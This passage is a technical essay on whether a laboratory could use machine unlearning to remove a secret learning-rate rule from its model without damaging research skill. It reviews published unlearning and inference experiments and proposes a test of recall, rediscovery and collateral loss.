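The forget set would contain four kinds of internal text: notes that state the rule, code that implements it, logs of training runs that used it, and transcripts of AI agents that worked on those runs. The adjacent knowledge is published optimisation research on subjects such as fixed schedules, gradient noise and the effect of batch size on the best learning rate. The retain set would represent the rest of machine learning, from designing networks to finding bugs in an evaluation.

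Very little of the forget set is secret. A log might have thousands of lines about loss and memory use, and only three that show the learning rate falling. Suppose 95% of the forget gradient comes from such ordinary material, and the ordinary and secret parts have perpendicular gradients of equal length. The formula s / (1 − s) for harmless text in a forget set then gives 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 units of damage per unit of useful forgetting. The laboratory could replace the documents with short statements of the rule, much as Sondej and Yang did with hazardous facts. If that reduced the ordinary share to 20%, the damage would fall to 0.25 units per unit of useful forgetting. But short statements might not cover every form in which the model learned the rule.

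Of the ordinary subjects that Li and colleagues removed with RMU, law is a closer match to a learning-rate rule than economics is. Removing law eliminated 74% of the model's above-chance accuracy in jurisprudence, while removing economics lowered its accuracy in econometrics by only 4.4 points. Law textbooks contain jurisprudence, much as notes on a learning-rate rule contain published optimisation theory. Econometrics is largely statistics, which a model also learns from many other fields. The comparison with law probably exaggerates the danger, because law is a whole discipline and the rule fits into three sentences. The economics result is not very reassuring either, because most of the collateral damage was in subjects that the researchers had not chosen to monitor.

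### Easier and harder than virology

The laboratory wrote the texts recently and knows where most of them are, so it doesn't need a classifier to find them among billions of web pages. It can leave them out of the next training run or confine them to a module, as in GRAM. Nothing has to be removed from a model whose training ended before the discovery.

If the internal texts entered the model only in a short final stage of training, the laboratory can also restore the weights it saved before that stage and repeat the stage without those texts. This takes far less compute than repeating pretraining, and it produces a retraining reference, which would take too much compute to produce for virology in a large model.

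A developer that removes bioweapons virology can accept some loss in medical virology, because most users never ask about it. But optimisation research is part of the model's job here, so a model that can no longer reason about noisy gradients is a worse researcher, even if its other scores stay the same.

The rule may also appear in unlabelled texts, such as the default settings of a shared code library or a table of learning rates in a report on another subject. Agent transcripts are a particular problem because models learn behaviour from them. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) uses "derived capability" for competence that comes from the forget set but extends beyond its examples, such as persistent habits in using tools. A model trained on the transcripts might compare the gradients of two half-batches whenever a run becomes unstable, even if it can't state the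 rule.

A model can also regain removed knowledge from what it reads while it works. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that even exact unlearning is not enough to control a model's knowledge, because someone can supply the removed material in the prompt. An agent with access to the laboratory's code could open the file that implements the rule, so the laboratory would also have to restrict access to its files.

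### Facts and skills

The numbers 500, 0.2 and 0.7 are facts that the model either can or cannot state. Using the rule well takes some skill, such as recognising when the measurement is too noisy to trust. Discovering such a rule takes general research skill, which the laboratory wants the model to keep. Most unlearning experiments test facts, but a few have tried to remove a skill.

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove coding ability by deleting neurons, the individual units inside a layer. They measured a neuron's importance for a collection of texts as its average activation, ignoring the sign, and then scored each neuron:

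score = importance for code / importance for other text

Pochinkov and Schoots scored each feed-forward neuron by dividing its average activation on code by its average activation on other text. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores 6, while one that averages 0.6 and 0.5 scores 1.2. The researchers deleted the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores for the damaged model, and repeated this. Recalculating helps because other neurons sometimes compensate for the deleted ones.

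In OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, reducing the accuracy of next-token predictions on code by about 35% also reduced accuracy on general text by 5%. When accuracy on code fell by about 80%, accuracy on general text fell by 20%. Beyond the first 35%, each further point lost on code therefore came with more than twice as much loss on general text, on average. The general text still contained some code, so the loss on text without code may be slightly smaller.

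The same method separated Python from other programming languages less well than it separated code from general text. The laboratory's problem is more like the Python case, because nearly everything the rule depends on is also part of the skill that should be kept. How well a model predicts code is also an imperfect measure of its programming ability, since it can lose a lot of one without losing as much of the other.

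Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, did less damage with a method that blocks a skill instead of deleting it. The method, Key Space Detection, records the activations inside a feed-forward layer while the model reads questions that need the skill. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of each activation, which together define a box:

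mean − α × standard deviation < activation < mean + α × standard deviation

If all the activations fall inside the box while the model answers a question, the program stops and prints an error message. The researchers applied the method to school mathematics, Python programming and reading comprehension in seven languages. In most cases, it cut performance on the target skill by more than 80% and on other skills and MMLU by less than 10%.

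Mathematics and programming questions are easy to tell apart. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box with α between 15 and 20 contained all the mathematics questions and none of the programming ones. A question about the secret rule and one about a published schedule would probably produce much more similar activations, so a box that contains the first could easily block the second too. The blocked skill also remains in the weights, as it does with GUARD-IT.

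Chess provides a closer parallel because the rule about check is a single rule within a larger skill. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained small language models on records of chess games. For some models, they kept moves made in check in the context but did not train the models to predict them. These moves covered about 7% of positions.

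In positions where the player to move was in check, a model of this kind with 64 million weights gave 48% of its probability to moves that were illegal only because of the check, against 2% for a fully trained model. It still ranked the legal moves almost as well as the fully trained model did. Where there were at least two legal replies, its highest-rated legal move was the one actually played in 64% of positions, against 68% for the fully trained model and 30% by chance.

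This is close to what the laboratory wants, a model that lacks one rule but keeps related competence. However, Marosi and Antal withheld the rule from the start, so their result does not show that removing a rule the model had already learned could achieve the same separation.

### An attempt to remove scientific claims

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) appears to be the closest published attempt to remove research knowledge. The computer-science part of its benchmark, SciUnlearn, covers 170 claims from 76 papers. Each claim has several questions in different formats, such as multiple choice and fill-in-the-blank, split into two sets. The unlearning method trains on one set, and the other tests whether it removed the claim or only the answers to the questions used for training. Further questions cover background from the same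 papers and claims from papers they cite.

The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers in three of the experiments.

| Experiment | Questions used for removal | Same claims, other questions | Background in the same papers | Claims in cited papers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, OLMo-3-7B, gradient difference | 94.2 → 58.2 | 89.2 → 88.2 | 83.5 → 72.0 | 90.8 → 84.2 | 58.8 → 56.4 |
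| Computer science, Llama-3-8B, gradient difference | 77.6 → 37.9 | 93.7 → 88.8 | 83.3 → 73.2 | 86.0 → 65.5 | 64.7 → 60.9 |
| Medicine, Llama-3-8B, NPO with a retain loss | 71.9 → 26.7 | 56.5 → 15.4 | 82.7 → 94.5 | 63.3 → 70.2 | 64.8 → 47.3 |

In both computer-science experiments, the model could still answer other questions about nearly all the claims, but its accuracy on background from the same papers fell by 10 to 12 points. Judged by those other questions, the method did more damage to neighbouring knowledge than to knowledge of the claims.

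In the medical experiment, the removal did extend to the other questions, but the model lost 44% of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU. Its scores on the background and cited claims rose, probably because the method trained it on such questions. This experiment changed all the model's weights, while the other two trained only a small set of added weights, which may explain part of the difference.

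These results are discouraging for removal after training, but they don't measure research ability. A published claim may also appear in later papers, while an unpublished rule should have fewer copies outside the forget set. In a qualitative analysis, Paul and colleagues found that papers less deeply rooted in the model's training were easier to forget, which is mildly encouraging for removing a recent secret.

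### How much else has to go

A model that has lost a fact may still be able to deduce it from other facts. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, define *deep unlearning* as also removing enough of those other facts to prevent this. For example, "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross" follows from the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, so deep unlearning must also remove at least one of them.

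Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four models, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictional people. They also wrote down 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. A *minimal deep unlearning set* consists of the target fact and just enough others to block every deduction. For a single target, this can mean removing more than ten facts. Most targets have several such sets, so the researchers used whichever one the method had come closest to removing:

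recall = facts removed from the minimal set / all facts in the minimal set

accuracy = other facts still known / all other facts

If a minimal set has 10 facts and the method removes 8, recall is 0.8. If the model still knows 552 of the other 690 facts, accuracy is also 0.8. The researchers tested four unlearning methods on 55 target facts, one at a time, and none reached an average of 0.8 on both measures. The best accuracy at a recall of at least 0.8 was 0.77, from gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, which means that removing one fact also removed almost a quarter of the facts the model should have kept. Accuracy fell more on family relationships, which are closer to the targets, than on birthplaces and jobs.

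Even a recall of 0.8 falls short of deep unlearning. A minimal set contains no unnecessary facts, so the target can still be deduced unless the method removes every fact in at least one such set. However, none of the four methods used a retain set, and using one would probably have reduced the damage.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to choose the supporting facts more carefully. They treat facts as links between people, places and objects. A route is a chain of links whose facts together imply the target. The method weights each link by the model's confidence in that fact, then removes the set of links with the lowest total weight that breaks every route it has found. Suppose one route uses facts A and B and another uses A and C, with weights of 0.9 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.6 for C. The method removes A, because B and C together weigh 1.1.

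They tested this *minimum cut* on 100 well-connected facts from *Harry Potter*, with much larger models than Wu and colleagues used. These are the results with NPO. The route score measures how far the removal weakened the supporting routes. A score of 1 means it broke every route, 0 means the model's confidence in them did not change, and a negative score means its confidence rose.

| Model and facts removed | Route score | Neighbouring answers unchanged | MMLU | Reasoning test |
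|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, none | 0 | 100% | 81.8% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, targets only | 0.79 | 88.9% | 81.2% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, targets and all supporting facts | 0.97 | 64.7% | 81.4% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, targets and minimum cut | 0.93 | 77.7% | 80.8% | 88.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B, none | 0 | 100% | 76.0% | 81.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B, targets only | 0.57 | 89.7% | 74.8% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B, targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0% | 73.2% | 0% |
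| Gemma-4-31B, targets and minimum cut | 0.70 | 90.0% | 74.2% | 71.2% |

Removing all the supporting facts from Gemma gave a perfect route score because it badly damaged the model. Its reasoning score fell to zero, but its MMLU score fell by less than 3 points, so testing with MMLU alone would not have revealed a severe loss for a research model. The minimum cut avoided this collapse but left more routes open.

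On Qwen, removing only the targets weakened most of the routes, even though the forget set contained none of the supporting facts. So some of this deep forgetting was collateral loss that happened to help. The minimum cut also became less effective as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average route score across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

Many of the facts that support the learning-rate rule are published research that the model needs. The laboratory would have to exclude those facts from the cut, which could then remove only internal facts, such as a log entry that shows the learning rate falling. If the rule can be deduced from published research alone, any method that blocked the deduction would have to remove something the model was supposed to keep.

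### Inferring the rule from hints

A model probably couldn't deduce the exact numbers 0.2 and 0.7 from published theory, but it might infer them from examples. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this kind of inference by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and cities disguised by labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no training text identified the disguised ones. When asked which city a label stood for, the model named the right one 56% of the time on average, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning.

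In another of their experiments, which is closer to the laboratory's case, they trained the model on inputs and outputs of 19 simple arithmetic functions, and it could then write down the formula for most of them. A training log also records inputs and outputs. If the learning rate falls from 0.0010 to 0.0007 and then to 0.00049, the multiplier is 0.7. If the log also records the cosine similarity at each check, the threshold must lie between the lowest value at which the learning rate stayed the same and the highest value at which it fell. A laboratory that removes its notes but keeps its logs in the training data may therefore still let the model infer the rule.

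The models often failed at harder versions of the task. They struggled with more complex formulas, and when the data came from a mixture of two unnamed functions, they identified the pair poorly, though better than the baseline. The training data was also unusually helpful, with about 5,000 examples for each disguised city and little irrelevant material. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models they tested were unlikely to be able to make such inferences in settings that mattered for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, and current models are far more capable than either.

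*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites later work in which models trained on examples of a behaviour could describe that behaviour when asked. Transcripts of agents that follow a rule without stating it might similarly teach a model the rule. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) treats this kind of problem as an inherent limit of unlearning, because harmless pieces of knowledge can combine to produce dangerous capabilities.

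How easily a model acquires a missing rule depends on how much the rest of its training supports it. In the chess experiments, Marosi and Antal call this support τ and measure it relative to what the skill's own examples add. If the model trains on a share f of those examples, its odds of choosing a legal escape from check, as a share of a fully trained model's odds, are

(f + τ) / (1 + τ)

As the models got better at the rest of the game, τ fell from about 0.15 to 0.015. For a model trained on none of the examples (f = 0), the odds therefore fell from 13% to 1.5% of the fully trained model's. The formula also worked for country capitals in a model with 7 billion weights, but it was much less accurate for several other skills.

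At the same time, the models came to need less text to catch up. When the researchers restored the missing training signal, the best models learned to respond to check with less than 1% of the text that an untrained model needed, or 3% to 7.5% counting the steps needed to restart the training program. An equally difficult but arbitrary rule, made by shuffling the correct answers, took 2.4 to 16 times as much text to learn as the real rule from the same starting points, presumably because knowing the rest of chess helped less with it.

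Published theory offers a lot of support for the idea behind the laboratory's rule, reducing the learning rate when gradients disagree, but very little for the threshold of 0.2. A model would therefore be much more likely to reconstruct the idea than the number.

### What removal could achieve

The hopeful view is that the laboratory has a much easier task than anyone trying to remove virology. It could leave a small, known collection of documents out of training, and the remaining text would still teach all of published optimisation research. The unavoidable loss should be tiny, and because nothing would be removed after training, no removal method could cause collateral loss. The chess models show that judgement can remain almost intact when a rule is missing. Most of the severe damage in other experiments came from removing entire fields after training, using forget sets full of harmless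 text. It may also be enough for the laboratory that someone who steals or questions the model can't get the rule directly, even if they could still work it out.

The sceptical view is that a competent model could rediscover the technique, because good researchers discover good techniques. Such a model has learned that gradients from different samples can disagree, that disagreement is a sign of noise, and that smaller steps reduce the effect of noise. It might then find the idea behind the rule in one experiment and workable numbers in a few dozen more. Removing enough knowledge to prevent this would make the model a poor researcher. If the rule is already in the weights, the experiments with scientific claims suggest that unlearning could damage the surrounding research knowledge and still leave the rule retrievable with a differently worded question.

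Both views could be correct, because the first is mainly about recall and the second about rediscovery. A model might be unable to state the rule today but find it after a week of experiments. Removal would then protect the secret only as far as those experiments take time and money. That protection could be substantial if the original discovery took thousands of training runs, but negligible if any capable agent would try the same idea within a few hours.

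### A test of recall, rediscovery and research skill

The laboratory could measure both effects with an experiment on its own models:

1. Save the weights before the internal documents enter training. From these weights, train one model on everything and a reference model on everything except the forget set. Repeat this with several random seeds.
2. Apply the removal method to the model that knows the rule.
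3. Test recall with open questions, multiple choice, unfinished code and several languages. Check whether the model uses the rule without being asked, and whether it relearns the rule faster than the reference does.
4. Give each model a training problem on which the rule helps, a fixed amount of computing power and no access to internal files. Count how often it finds a rule that works in the same way.
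5. Test published optimisation research separately, with questions that the model must answer in its own words and practical tasks such as diagnosing an unstable run.
6. Test general research ability on benchmarks such as RE-Bench, which sets open-ended engineering problems in machine learning, and PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce published papers.

For the fifth step, the laboratory could borrow the measurements of *PreUnlearn* (2026), which separately track damage to the forget set, to held-out passages close to it in meaning, and to more distant knowledge. *PreUnlearn* varies only the forget set, keeping the model and unlearning method fixed. The same design would show whether forgetting short statements of the rule does less harm than forgetting whole logs and transcripts.

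A hypothetical set of results shows how to read the test:

| Measure | Model that knows the rule | Reference | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the rule | 95% | 3% | 4% |
| Rediscovery within the budget | – | 30% | 12% |
| Published optimisation research | 82% | 81% | 70% |
| General research benchmarks | 61% | 59% | 57% |

The method removed almost all recall of the secret rule, but comparison with the reference model shows that it also lowered the score on published optimisation research by 11 points. The model also rediscovers the rule less often than the reference, which never learned it, so it has probably lost research skill. A rediscovery rate well above the reference's would suggest that some of the secret was still in the weights. The best result is therefore a rate equal to the reference's, rather than the zero a laboratory might be tempted to aim for.

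The reference also matters for the research benchmarks, because a model without the rule should score slightly lower if the rule helps on some of the tasks. That part of the fall is not collateral loss, and in the example it accounts for 2 of the 4 points lost. Benchmarks on which the original model already scores near the maximum would be a poor choice because they could hide a moderate loss of ability.

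The rediscovery test needs many attempts per model. With 50 attempts each, the difference between success rates of 30% and 50% has a standard error of about 10 points, so even a gap that large is only about twice the standard error. The laboratory should also repeat the test with different limits on the number of training runs, to measure how much work a model needs to find the rule. A competent model might find it in 5% of attempts with 10 training runs and in 80% with 1,000.
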